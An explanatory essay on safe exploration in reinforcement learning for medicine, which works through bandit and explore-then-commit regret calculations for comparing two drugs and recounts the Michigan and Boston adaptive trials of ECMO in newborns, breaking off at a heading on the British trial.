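# Safe exploration in clinical reinforcement learning: what trial-and-error learning costs patients and health services

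## What trial and error means when the trial is a patient's treatment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program chooses an action, records what follows, and adjusts its later choices to get better results. Such programs have learned to play games, steer robots and select online advertisements. Researchers have also applied the method to medicine, where treatment often consists of a series of decisions about which drug to give, at what dose, and when to see the patient again. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) surveys uses ranging from chronic disease and intensive care to diagnosis and hospital scheduling.

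A reinforcement learning program can learn whether an untested treatment option works only if a patient receives it, and some options will turn out worse than the care that patient would otherwise have had. Safe exploration tries to keep such trials within a stated limit on harm, cost or shortfall against standard care. This is harder when there are few patients to learn from, and a hospital unit may see only a few dozen suitable ones a year.

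### A phone call every Monday

Suppose a hospital cares for people with heart failure at home. Each patient steps on a connected scale every morning and answers a few questions about breathlessness. Every Monday for months, a program decides whether each patient gets a call from a nurse or an automatic text message that week.

The *state* is the information about the patient at the moment of decision, such as recent weight, symptoms, age and whether the patient answered the phone last week. The *action* is the call or the text. The *reward* is a number that measures how well things went afterwards, such as one point for each day out of hospital. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action for a patient in a given state. "Call everyone who has gained two kilograms since last Monday" is a policy, and so is whatever the nurses did before the program was introduced. That existing standard of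 care is usually the *baseline policy*, against which any shortfall is measured.

The same terms apply on a hospital ward. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which the state includes vital signs and laboratory tests, and the actions include intravenous fluids and ventilator settings. The reward usually combines a short-term score of how ill the patient is with a long-term outcome such as survival.

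The reward must be chosen carefully because the program learns to improve whatever the reward measures. Yu and colleagues describe cancer work in which researchers scored a death at minus 60 and a cure at plus 15. Such weights depend heavily on clinicians' personal experience, and it is unclear how different weights would change the resulting treatment plan. Phone-based programmes often base the reward on behaviour that can be measured quickly, as a proxy for health. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) treats whether a better score brings lasting health as a separate question.

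### When today's action changes next week's patient

In the simplest version of the example, a call affects only the week in which the nurse makes it. Researchers call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to work out which pays best, and pulling a lever doesn't change the machines. Likewise, the program only needs to compare how calls and texts turn out for patients in the same state.

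Real calls also affect what happens later. A nurse who notices fluid building up and arranges a change of medication leaves the patient healthier the following Monday, while weekly calls for no clear reason may lead a patient to stop answering. The program now has to account for each action's effect on the patient's later state as well as its immediate result. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process.

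*Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring* (Tamizholi, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) presents a model close to the nurse-call example. A patient's health moves up or down one level in each period, and it is more likely to move up under intensive monitoring than under ordinary monitoring. At the bottom level, the home service ends and emergency care takes over. Much of the benefit of intensive monitoring therefore comes later, because a patient who moves up a level today stays further from the bottom for some time.

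The number of decisions per patient is a rough guide to whether a problem fits the bandit description. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that a trial which assigns each new participant to a treatment once can often be treated as a bandit, while a programme that makes repeated decisions for the same person is unlikely to be one. Designers may still deliberately choose a bandit, or another short-sighted method, because it has fewer quantities to estimate and so makes steadier choices when data are scarce. However, it favours quick gains. In the heart failure programme, a bandit would credit this Monday's call with a good week but fail to account for the patient's growing irritation.

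### Why a program must sometimes choose what looks second-best

Suppose that after a month the program has records of a dozen mildly ill patients who got calls and a dozen similar patients who got texts. Two of the patients who got calls went into hospital, and none of those who got texts did. *Exploitation* means choosing the action that looks best on the data so far, which here means sending texts from now on. But two admissions in a dozen could easily be bad luck. *Estimation error* is the difference between an action's estimated effect and its true effect, and with so few patients it can be large enough to make the worse option look better.

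If the program overrates calls, it keeps choosing them, and the disappointing results lower its estimate. But if it underrates calls, it stops choosing them and gets no new results, so the mistake can last indefinitely. This is the reason for *exploration*, which means choosing an action that currently looks second-best, or is uncertain, in order to learn its effect.

*Regret* is the total outcome lost compared with always having used the best policy. It includes what patients lose when the program explores and when it exploits a wrong estimate, so a program that never explores can still accumulate a lot of regret. Hospitals cannot compute regret because, as Gazi and colleagues note, that would require knowing the best policy, which is unknown.

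The crudest way for a program to explore is to pick an action at random on a small, fixed share of occasions. Yu and colleagues were surprised to find that most medical applications did this. *Thompson sampling* instead chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. If there is a one-in-five chance that calls are the better option for a group of patients, the program calls about one in five of them and adjusts that share as results come in.

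How much exploration is worthwhile depends on what the learning is for. A researcher who wants an accurate figure for every characteristic of a patient has to keep forcing trials of every option, and the losses accumulate at a steady rate. An app-based treatment service needs to know only enough to recommend well, so *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) proposes exploring only where the uncertainty is large enough that a better policy might still exist.

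Small samples remain a problem. Gazi and colleagues warn that a method with a proven upper bound on its long-run regret can still perform very poorly at the start, when it is already affecting patients' care. *Pooling*, which means learning one model from many patients' data instead of one model per patient, makes the early estimates more stable but pushes everyone towards the treatment that suits the average patient. The number of people who must receive the less effective treatment before the better one is clear can be calculated, and it rises steeply as the difference between the treatments shrinks.

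### Records, simulators and patients

Everything so far describes *online* learning, in which the program updates its policy while treating people. *Offline reinforcement learning* derives a policy from existing records without trying any new action. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this poses no risk during training because the program does not interact with the real world.

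Learning from existing records is limited because they contain only what clinicians chose to do. If nurses never phoned patients with mild symptoms, no analysis of the records can show how a call would have affected those patients. *Coverage* is the extent to which the data include the actions a new policy would choose, in the states where it would choose them. Poor coverage also undermines *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how another would perform. Some uncertainty about the new policy therefore remains when the first patients receive treatment under it.

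The famous successes of reinforcement learning mostly avoided this problem, because a program can play millions of games and lose most of them without hurting anyone. Gazi and colleagues cite the program that beat champion human drivers at Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game. It learned entirely in simulation and then raced with a fixed policy, since the cars and rules barely change between races. But Yu and colleagues consider it difficult or even impossible to build an accurate model of the human body and its response to drugs. Conditions in medicine also vary more, because patients differ from one another and the devices and habits of care can change within a few years.

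Some treatment mistakes cannot be undone. Yu and colleagues remark that engineers can stand a fallen robot up again, but nobody can bring back a patient after a fatal treatment. Wachi and colleagues explain that conventional algorithms assume a program can eventually get from any state to any other, so a mistake only wastes time. That assumption fails when a mistake causes death or a stroke.

### What exploration can cost

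The most obvious loss is that the patient being treated does worse, like the man who got a text in the week when a call would have caught his swollen ankles. Averages can hide such losses, even after learning has finished. In an invented example from *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. In half of the cases, the policy with the best total result still leaves the patient worse off than the other treatment would have.

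*Burden* is the effort, annoyance or fatigue that interventions cause a patient, and it can make later interventions less effective. People in an eight-week programme described in *Investigating the Role of Situational Disruptors in Engagement with Digital Mental Health* (2025) got used to the daily text messages, found answering them increasingly tedious, and lost motivation. A learning algorithm can easily attribute this effect to the wrong message. A message in week six may fail because the trials of weeks one to five wore out the patient's attention, but the algorithm will lower its rating of the week-six message.

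Patients who find the messages burdensome may drop out. A patient who deletes the app loses every later benefit of the programme, including the good policy that the exploration was meant to find. The software also loses data, and the patients who leave are likely to be those whom the messages bothered most. If it treats their missing responses as neutral results, it will overestimate the benefit of the messages that drove them away.

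Exploration also uses up staff time and supplies. Tamizholi and colleagues point out that closer attention in remote monitoring can mean more frequent data review, more phone calls and more in-person visits. Time spent on calls that do no good is taken from other patients, who may not even be in the programme. Researchers usually calculate regret only from what the reward measures. If the reward is days out of hospital, the calculation leaves out wasted nurse hours and patients' annoyance unless the designers include them.

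### Three meanings of "safe"

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines exploration as safe when every policy the program uses along the way, including the final one, is safe. Researchers differ on what a policy must be safe from.

In one sense of safe exploration, the program must never cross a hard limit at any step, such as giving a dose above a set level or leaving a patient with rapid weight gain without a call. To respect the limit from the first patient on, somebody must already know at least one safe option, because a program with no information cannot pick a first trial that is certain to be harmless. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) also requires a known bound on how fast effects can change from one option to the next. If 10 milligrams is safe, and one more milligram can lower blood pressure only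 by a known small amount, the program can try 11. If the effect might jump, experience at 10 milligrams doesn't show that 11 is safe. Delayed effects add to the difficulty, because a drug that builds up slowly can carry a patient over the limit days after the last dose, so stopping it only when the patient nears the limit can be too late.

"Safe" can also mean never falling far below standard care. The limit is an *exploration budget*, the largest total shortfall below the baseline policy that exploration may cause. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, object that a budget averaged over all patients lets a program concentrate its experiments on one of them, and they set a limit for each patient instead. Applying this definition requires an estimate of how well standard care would do for each patient and a bound on the harm that a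 single departure from it could cause. If one untried action could use up the whole budget, the program cannot explore at all. Nor does the definition guarantee good care if the baseline itself is poor.

The comparison with standard care matters more in a clinic than in robotics. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) treat weak performance during learning as tolerable as long as the safety limit holds. That is reasonable for a robot, which can walk slowly without falling over, but weak performance harms a patient with heart failure even within the safety limit.

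The third meaning is keeping the total burden within a limit, for instance five calls per patient per month or forty nurse hours per week. Any single step may be burdensome as long as the total stays within the limit. Someone must assign a number to the burden of each action, which is easy for hours and hard for irritation; Tamizholi and colleagues suggest surveying patients. The program must also predict how much burden the rest of the treatment will add. Wendl and colleagues do this using a known, cautious fallback policy. Their method adds the burden so far to a pessimistic estimate of the burden still to come under the fallback, and switches to the fallback once the sum reaches the limit. The limit can hold on average, so that some patients exceed it, or for practically every patient. Wachi and colleagues note that the stricter version usually brings poorer results on the main goal.

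These aims can conflict. When little is known, Tamizholi and colleagues recommend initially assuming that intensive monitoring is far more effective than ordinary monitoring and hardly more burdensome. The early policy then tends to monitor patients more closely than necessary, which delays critical illness but takes up nurses' time and tries patients' patience. Keeping everyone under intensive monitoring permanently would protect their health even more, but it would place a heavy burden on nurses and patients, and the hospital would never learn which patients do just as well without it.

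## A worked example: how many patients must receive the worse of two treatments

Suppose the heart failure clinic has two drugs for patients who are retaining fluid. Drug A clears the fluid within a week in 50% of patients, and drug B in 65%, but nobody at the clinic knows these figures. Each patient takes one course of one drug, and the result does not affect the next patient's condition, so this is a bandit problem. A patient who gets A instead of B has a 15-percentage-point lower chance of success. The regret, counted in successes, is therefore 0.15 times the number of patients who get A.

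### How a greedy rule can lose the better drug

A *greedy* rule always exploits, giving each new patient the drug with the higher success rate so far. Suppose it starts by giving each drug to one patient. The chance that A works in its first patient (50%) and B fails in its first (35%) is 17.5%. A's success rate is then 100% and B's is zero. Later failures will pull A's rate down towards 50%, but its first success keeps the rate above zero, so the rule never gives B to a second patient.

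Both drugs may also fail at first, again with a probability of 17.5%. A clinic following the rule then tosses a coin for each patient until one of the drugs works, and that drug stays ahead from then on. A works first in 43% of these cases. In total, at least 25% of clinics that followed the rule would end up giving everyone the worse drug. The average regret across all clinics is at least 37 successes per 1,000 patients.

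### Testing both drugs before choosing one

An *explore-then-commit* rule gives each drug to a fixed number of patients, compares the results, and gives the winner to everyone else. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) describes such rules as simple and widely used, including in clinical trials. The number is hard to choose because the wrong drug may win if the test is too short, and too many patients get A if it is too long.

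Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, calculate the expected regret for results with a standard deviation of 1. For any other standard deviation, their formula becomes:

regret = Δ · [ m + (N − 2m) · Φ( −Δ√m / (σ√2) ) ]

- N is the total number of patients.
- m is the number of patients who get each drug during the test.
- Δ (delta) is the gap between the two true success rates, here 0.15.
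- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of one patient's result, which measures how much results scatter by chance. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, it is 0.50 for drug A and 0.48 for drug B, so 0.5 is close enough for both.
- Φ (phi) is the probability that a quantity following the standard bell curve falls below a given value. Φ(0) is one half, and Φ(−1.64) is about 5%.

The square brackets contain the expected number of patients who get A. The test accounts for m of them. The remaining N − 2m patients get A only if A wins the test, and Φ gives the probability of that. After m patients per drug, B should be ahead by Δm successes on average. This lead has a standard deviation of σ√(2m), where the 2 appears because both drugs' results vary. A wins if the lead drops below zero, which is Δm / (σ√(2m)) = Δ√m / (σ√2) standard deviations below its average.

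With 100 patients and 15 per drug, B should be ahead by 2.25 successes, with a standard deviation of 2.74. There is a 21% chance that the lead is zero or less, which is at least 0.82 standard deviations below the average. So 15 patients get A during the test, and on average another 14 of the remaining 70 get it afterwards. The regret is 4.4 successes, compared with 7.5 if a coin toss decided the treatment for all 100 patients.

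Trying every possible m gives the lowest regret for three sizes of clinic:

| Patients (N) | Best m per drug | Share of patients in the test | Chance of choosing the wrong drug | Average number who get drug A | Regret in successes | Regret per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 30% | 21% | 29 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 14% | 4% | 103 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 155 | 3% | 0.4% | 195 | 29.3 | 0.3 |

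The smallest clinic gives the worse drug to the fewest patients. But a clinic with 100 patients puts ten times as large a share of them in the test as a clinic with 10,000, and its regret per patient is fifteen times as high. A small clinic has few future patients to benefit from the test, so it does best to stop testing early and accept a one-in-five chance of choosing the wrong drug. About half of its regret comes from the test and half from wrong choices afterwards.

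Reducing the chance of error from 21% to 5% would take about 60 patients per drug, or 120 in total, which is more than the small clinic has. If it split all 100 of its patients equally between the drugs, it would still have a 7% chance of choosing the wrong one, and no patients would be left to receive the chosen drug. A conventional trial at the usual statistical thresholds would need about 170 patients per drug, because it must also limit the risk of finding a difference where none exists.

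In the clinic with 1,000 patients, explore-then-commit clearly beats the greedy rule, with a regret of 15 successes against at least 37. With 100 patients, explore-then-commit has a regret of 4.4, against at least 3.7 for the greedy rule. The greedy rule's lower bound leaves out some of the ways it can go wrong, so these figures do not show which rule is better for 100 patients, but the advantage of a planned test has largely disappeared.

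### What if the clinic doesn't know the gap?

Calculating the best m requires Δ, which the clinic doesn't know. The number of patients needed for a given chance of error grows with the inverse square of this gap. If B were only 5 percentage points better than A, holding the error to 5% would take about 540 patients per drug instead of 60. But a wrong choice would do less harm, since each patient would lose only a third as much.

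Garivier and colleagues conclude that there is no reasonable way to fix the length of the test in advance when the gap is unknown. This matters less for a small clinic. With 100 patients and a true gap of 15 points, any test of 10 to 20 patients per drug has a regret within 0.15 successes of the lowest possible. But a clinic with 1,000 patients that stopped after 15 per drug would still have the 21% chance of choosing the worse drug, which the remaining 970 patients would then receive.

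The program can instead use the results to decide when to end the test. It alternates between the drugs and stops testing once one is far enough ahead, so a lucky run of clear results ends the test early. Garivier and colleagues prove that, for a known gap and a very large number of patients, this cuts the regret to a quarter of the regret under the best fixed test. A program that never commits, and can return to the other drug whenever results are poor, cuts it to an eighth of the fixed test's regret. If the gap is unknown, never committing halves the regret compared with the best rule that tests and then commits. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) derives the same limits for rules that commit.

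These factors describe the long run. In simulations with 400,000 repetitions, Garivier and colleagues found that the rules ranked differently over short runs. A rule that tested until one option was clearly ahead and then committed to it did very well. The more flexible rules overtook it only once the number of decisions, multiplied by the square of the gap in standard deviations, was much larger than 10. That product is 9 for the clinic with 100 patients and 90 for the clinic with 1,000, so the smaller clinic is below the range where the more flexible rules do better.

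### Ten types of patients

So far B has been better for everyone. Now suppose there are ten equally common types of patients, each type does better on one of the drugs by 15 points, and the program learns about each type separately. A clinic with 1,000 patients then has 100 of each type, and the first row of the table applies to each type. The clinic tests the drugs on 300 patients instead of 140, and the regret rises from 15 successes to 44. On average, two of the ten types end up with the wrong drug. The chance that all ten get the right one is about 10%.

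With 100 patients, ten of each type, the best test leaves a regret of about 6.5 successes, hardly better than the 7.5 from tossing coins. Limiting the chance of error to 5% within each type would take about 1,200 patients.

Ten types is also a small number. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether they have diabetes or take a certain tablet, define 1,024 types. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this kind of growth the "curse of dimensionality". In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) point out that real problems are often easier than they look from the number of types, because many of their parts do not depend on one another. If diabetes does not affect how the drugs work, the program can ignore it and halve the number of types. Pooling data from patients who respond alike also helps.

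### Several decisions in a row

The number of options also grows with the number of visits. Choosing between two drugs at each of ten visits gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences, because the number of sequences is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps. Giving each sequence to 60 different patients would take more than 61,000 people.

A program can usually do better by learning about each visit separately and combining the lessons, but for that it needs to know the patient's state at each visit. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) considers problems in which the true state is hidden and there is practically no feedback until the end. It shows that for any learning algorithm there is such a problem in which the number of patients needed is at least proportional to K^H/ε², where K is the number of actions,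 H is the number of steps, and ε (epsilon) is the shortfall from the best policy that the user will tolerate. Most treatments are less extreme, since blood pressure or weight gives some indication along the way. A treatment whose only informative result is survival at the end comes closer to this case.

Even when the program sees the state at every step, there is a minimum. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove that the expected number of patients is at least

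H³ · S · A / (3456 · ε²) · ln(1/δ)

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and δ (delta, in lower case) the permitted chance of ending up with a policy that falls short by more than ε. The result rests on several assumptions:

- The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and ε refers to the total over all steps.
- An action's effect may change from one step to the next.
- The algorithm must reach its target in every problem of this kind, and the bound holds for the hardest one.
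- There are at least six states, two actions and four steps; ε is at most H/24; and δ is at most 1/16.
- The states fit into a branching tree whose depth is at most a third of the number of steps. If the tree is deeper than that, the bound grows exponentially with H.

With ten states, two actions, ten decisions per patient, a tolerated shortfall of 0.15 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the minimum is about 770 patients. The constant 3,456 comes from simplifications in the proof, so the hardest problems probably need far more patients.

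The construction behind the proof can be read as a medical example. A patient waits, and the doctor may begin treatment at any of several visits. Exactly one combination of visit, state and action gives a slightly higher chance of recovery than the others, which are all equal. The program has to search through roughly H × S × A combinations. A recovered patient collects rewards for a number of steps proportional to H, so a shortfall of ε in the total corresponds to a difference of only about ε/H in the chance of recovery. As with the two drugs, the number of patients needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference, which here is (H/ε)². Multiplying this by the number of combinations gives the H³ in the formula. If actions have the same effect at every step, the H³ becomes H², as Dann and Brunskill (2015) had found earlier in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon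 Reinforcement Learning*.

The number of patients needed depends more on how far ahead the program must plan than on how long the treatment lasts. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed, which depends on the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps a program must plan ahead to choose well. With two actions and ten steps, the bound is 5,110 samples if the effective horizon is ten, and 50 if it is two. A known algorithm comes within a modest factor of this bound. So if the benefit of each week's choice is clear within a fortnight, a program may be able to learn from a small group of patients, even if the treatment runs for months.

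### How the standard rules spend exploration

In the example with two drugs and 100 patients, suppose that ten patients have had each drug. A has worked in six of them and B in five, so B has had some bad luck. The greedy rule would give the next patient A. Three standard rules still allow B to be chosen, each in a different way.

The crude method of picking at random for a fixed share of patients is called *epsilon-greedy*, because it is greedy with the rest, giving them the drug with the better results so far. If the share is 10% and A has the better results so far, the next patient gets B with a probability of 5%, because half of the random picks are A. The rule ignores how close the two results are. It also never stops exploring, so even after it has correctly identified B as the better drug, it still gives A to 5% of patients. Over 10,000 patients, the regret is about 75 successes, compared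 with 29 for the best explore-then-commit test.

An *upper confidence bound* rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each drug's success rate and picks the drug with the higher total. In a version that Garivier and colleagues analyse, the bonus is σ√((2/n) · ln(N/n)), where n is the number of patients who have had the drug and N is the total number of patients there will be. After ten patients each, both drugs have a bonus of 0.34, so A scores 0.94 and B 0.84. The next patient gets A, and A's bonus shrinks. If A keeps working in about 60% of patients, B's score overtakes A's after about seven more, and B is tried again. The rule therefore explores the drug with less data, as long as that drug could plausibly be the better one.

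Under Thompson sampling, the next patient has about a one-in-three chance of getting B, which is the probability that B is the better drug if the program started with no information about either. The program explores less as evidence builds up. If A had worked in 30 of 60 patients and B in 39 of 60, A would still have about a 5% chance of being the better drug, so about one patient in twenty would get it.

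That last figure is the same whether 10,000 patients are still to come or only ten. Finding out that A is better after all would be very valuable if 10,000 remained, but if only ten did, hardly anyone could benefit and the sensible choice would be to give them all B. Thompson sampling does not account for the number of patients remaining, so it can explore too much in a short study.

Che and McInerney (2025), in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, observed this in simulations built from film ratings. A program had to learn which of 5, 10 or 15 new films to recommend to 500 or 5,000 users, who arrived in a handful of batches. The simplest competing rule recommended films at random to the first batch and never explored again. In one setting with five films, 500 users and ten equal batches, Thompson sampling had about 80% more regret than this rule, and with 5,000 users it had 2.4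 times as much. However, the simple rule performed badly when the first batch was very small, and Thompson sampling was slightly ahead in a few settings. A third method, which calculated after each batch how much exploration was still worthwhile for the remaining users, beat Thompson sampling in every setting.

A dull film does less harm than a failed treatment, but the simulations may exaggerate the problem for a clinic that compares two drugs. Each film had 128 unknown quantities, one for each characteristic of a user, so 500 ratings left a lot of uncertainty and Thompson sampling kept exploring. The program also adjusted only after each full batch of ratings. A health programme that tracks many characteristics of few patients, and gets its results weeks later, faces similar difficulties.

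### Can differences between patients replace exploration?

All of these rules sometimes give a patient a drug that looks inferior. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) notes that this may be unethical in medicine. It proves that under certain conditions a greedy rule learns as fast, up to a constant factor, as the best rules that explore.

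When patients differ from one another, a program can learn about both treatments without deliberately giving anyone the one it thinks is worse for them. Suppose that one drug suits patients whose kidneys work better than average, the other suits those whose kidneys work worse, and the program doesn't know which is which. Whatever it believes, it will consider one drug best for the first group and the other best for the second, so it will keep giving both drugs to new patients. If it has matched them the wrong way round, the results will show it.

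The proof needs the following conditions:

- There are only two treatments.
- Patients arrive at random from a population that does not change, and the expected result of each treatment is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics, or a simple transformation of such a sum.
- Patients are varied enough. However the program currently divides them between the treatments, those who get each treatment must still differ in every characteristic and every combination of characteristics. Bastani and colleagues call this *covariate diversity*.
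- Few patients are close to the point where both treatments are equally good. The greedy rule still learns without this condition, but more slowly.

Covariate diversity fails if part of a treatment's effect is the same for every patient, which statisticians call an intercept. In the example of drugs A and B, the intercept is the whole effect, because B is 15 points better for everyone. After an unlucky start, no patient's characteristics will make B look better than A, so the greedy rule can get stuck as described above. Many real drugs probably have some advantage or disadvantage that applies to all patients. When Bastani and colleagues added an intercept to their simulations, the greedy rule sometimes settled on the wrong policy, and its average regret kept growing at a steady rate.

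Like other long-run limits on regret, the guarantee is also of little use for small samples, because its constant becomes very large when patients differ only slightly. Without covariate diversity, a greedy rule may still succeed by luck. Bastani and colleagues show that the guaranteed chance of success is higher when results are less noisy, there are fewer treatments and each treatment starts with more patients. A small clinic with noisy results meets few of these conditions.

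Bastani and colleagues therefore propose a compromise, *Greedy-First*. It starts with the greedy rule and regularly checks whether each treatment is getting enough patients who differ from one another. If not, it switches to a rule that explores. In simulations with an intercept, it switched in only 69 of 1,000 runs, or in 139 when the programs lacked correct background information, and it had less regret than either the greedy rule or the rules that always explored. Because the check itself needs data, Bastani and colleagues advise waiting until the number of patients is much larger than the number of treatments times the number of characteristics. With two drugs and ten characteristics, that means well over 20 patients before the program can detect a problem.

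They also tested the rules on four sets of health data that already recorded the right answer for each patient. The greedy rule and Greedy-First did best on two of these sets, one on brain activity and one on eye movements. On the third, recordings of fetal heartbeats, the greedy rule got stuck on worse choices and Greedy-First did best.

The fourth set concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and whose correct dose varies widely between patients. The program chose between a low, a medium and a high dose, and scored one point for each correct choice. The greedy rule had the lowest regret, but it never gave anyone the high dose. Very few patients needed that dose, so the rule lost fewer points by never giving it than it would have lost by learning whom it suited. Greedy-First detected the gap and began to explore, but scored worse within the number of patients available. Bastani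 and colleagues expect that Greedy-First would have overtaken the greedy rule with more patients, and that the greedy rule would have done badly if mistakes with high-dose patients had counted for more. Under the greedy rule, every patient who needed the high dose would have received a lower one and remained at risk of a clot.

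## The newborn lung-support trials: shifting patients to the better arm in very small samples

When a wrong choice can be fatal, doctors want as few patients as possible to get the treatment that looks worse. In the early 1980s, a University of Michigan team comparing treatments for newborn babies with failing lungs used a method that shifts patients towards whichever treatment is doing better. It shifted them so quickly that only one baby received the standard treatment. Many doctors elsewhere found the result unconvincing, and the argument continued until a British trial ended in 1995.

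Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) does the work of the lungs outside the body. A tube drains blood from a large vein, a pump pushes it past a membrane where it takes up oxygen, and another tube returns it. This lets the lungs rest, whereas a ventilator forces oxygen into them under pressure and can damage them further. ECMO also has serious risks. Surgeons must open blood vessels in the neck, and the drugs that prevent clotting can cause bleeding in the brain.

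In earlier work at three centres, 28 of 40 dying babies with a birth weight above two kilograms survived with ECMO. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, put the death rate among similar babies in their unit before ECMO at more than 90%. They felt obliged to run a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold a treatment that could save lives. A trial in adults in the 1970s had found no improvement in survival, which was also a reason for caution.

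The usual roles of new and standard treatment were therefore reversed. Conventional care was the baseline policy but looked worse than the new treatment, so exploration meant giving a baby conventional care. A rule that only forbids doing worse than standard care would have allowed this, so it would not have protected any of the babies.

### Drawing treatments from an urn

The Michigan team used a method called *randomised play-the-winner*, which works like drawing balls from an urn:

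1. The urn starts with one ECMO ball and one conventional ball.
2. For each new baby, the statisticians draw a ball at random, which decides the treatment, and put it back.
3. If the baby recovers, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, they add a ball for the other treatment.
4. Once they have added ten balls of one kind, every later baby gets that treatment.

The method needs quick results, and here the outcome was usually clear within a few days. The statisticians, who did not know which of the two codes stood for ECMO, delivered each assignment in a sealed envelope.

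The first baby had an even chance of either treatment, was assigned ECMO and survived, so the urn then held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second baby had a one-in-three chance of conventional care, was assigned it and died. The team then added another ECMO ball, which made the odds of ECMO three to one. The next eight babies were all assigned ECMO and survived, and the odds had reached ten to one by the tenth baby's draw. After that baby survived, the team had added ten ECMO balls, so the last two babies received ECMO without a draw. In total, eleven babies received ECMO and survived, and one received conventional care and died.

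Such a lopsided split was quite likely from the start. If ECMO always succeeds and conventional care always fails, the urn gains an ECMO ball after every baby, whichever treatment the baby drew. The nth baby's chance of conventional care is then 1/(n + 1). Of ten babies, two get conventional care on average, and there is a 36% chance that at most one does.

Bartlett and colleagues concluded afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, under the same assumptions, an average of three babies in ten would have received conventional care, and there would have been a 13% chance that at most one did. A trial can also guarantee each treatment a minimum number of patients. In *Learning Modular Safe Policies in the Bandit Setting*, Aboutalebi, Precup and Schuster (2019) propose an algorithm for adaptive trials that returns to a treatment whenever fewer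 than log(t) patients have received it when patient t arrives. Over twelve patients, that gives each treatment at least three.

### Why the result failed to persuade

One death is weak evidence of how dangerous conventional care was, yet Bartlett and colleagues wrote that their study "proves that ECMO improves survival". A baby given conventional care would have an 80% chance of dying if that care saved 20% of such babies, and a 40% chance if it saved 60%. The death therefore favours the lower survival rate by only two to one. Three deaths in three babies would have favoured it by eight to one.

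The one baby in the comparison group was also a poor basis for comparison. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, reports that commentators considered him the most severely ill patient in the study. The baby entered the study at five days old, and the autopsy found severe lung damage.

The case for ECMO therefore depended on the claim that nearly all such babies had died in the past. The Michigan team gave no detailed data on those earlier patients, and care may have improved since. Another hospital had then recently treated 15 babies with persistent pulmonary hypertension, a condition in which too little blood flows through the lungs. It reported that all 15 survived on a gentler form of ventilation. Those babies may have been less ill, but the report made it harder to assume that nearly all babies would die under conventional care.

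The Michigan team had planned the trial to have at least a 95% chance of picking the better treatment if that treatment saved at least 80% of babies and the gap was at least 40 percentage points. A statistical objection was that the rule would pick a winner even if the treatments were equal, in which case ECMO would have won half the time. Berry (1989), in *Ethics and ECMO*, replied that this 50% error rate is an average over every result the trial might have produced and does not take into account the result it did produce. This is a fair reply to the 50% figure, but it does not address the shortage of patients given conventional treatment, which Berry proposed to make up for with historical records.

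Outcomes after recovery also had no effect on the urn. Three of the eleven babies who survived on ECMO died later: one at 18 months, after a brain haemorrhage during treatment, one after complications from heart surgery, and one from a muscle disease. At least four others had delayed development or mild neurological problems. With no survivors of conventional care for comparison, the team could not tell how much of this harm came from ECMO and how much from the original illness.

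### Boston: stopping after four deaths

Doctors at two Harvard hospitals decided they needed another trial before using ECMO routinely. They, too, expected a large difference. In their records for 1982 and 1983, they found 13 babies with severe persistent pulmonary hypertension, 11 of whom had died on conventional care.

Ware describes their two-stage design. In the first stage, two of every four babies received ECMO and two received conventional care, in random order. Once four babies had died on either treatment, this stage would end and all later babies would get the other treatment. The second stage would last until four babies had died on that treatment too, or enough had survived to establish that it was better.

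The limit of four deaths was a kind of exploration budget. Ware calculated how different limits would affect the trial's *power*, its chance of detecting a real difference. If conventional care saved 20% of babies and ECMO saved 80%, the power would be 55% with a limit of three deaths per treatment, 77% with four, and 84% with five.

When the fourth baby on conventional care died, 19 babies had entered the trial, ten on conventional care and nine on ECMO. No baby on ECMO had died. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and one of them died.

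Conventional care did much better than expected. O'Rourke and colleagues (1989), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and conventional medical therapy in neonates*, admitted babies who met criteria for an 85% likelihood of dying, but only four of the ten given conventional care died. If the 85% figure had been right, the chance of four or fewer deaths would have been about one in 700. Ware acknowledges that the figure suffered from selection bias, because the doctors had searched their records for a subgroup with high mortality. The same kind of search would mislead a learning program that used old records as its starting point.

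The death limit also helped less than the doctors had hoped. They had rejected an ordinary trial with ten babies on each treatment, which would have been enough to test for the expected difference, because eight or more babies might have died on conventional care. But the randomised stage of their own trial included nearly the same number of babies.

### The British trial and the cost of delay

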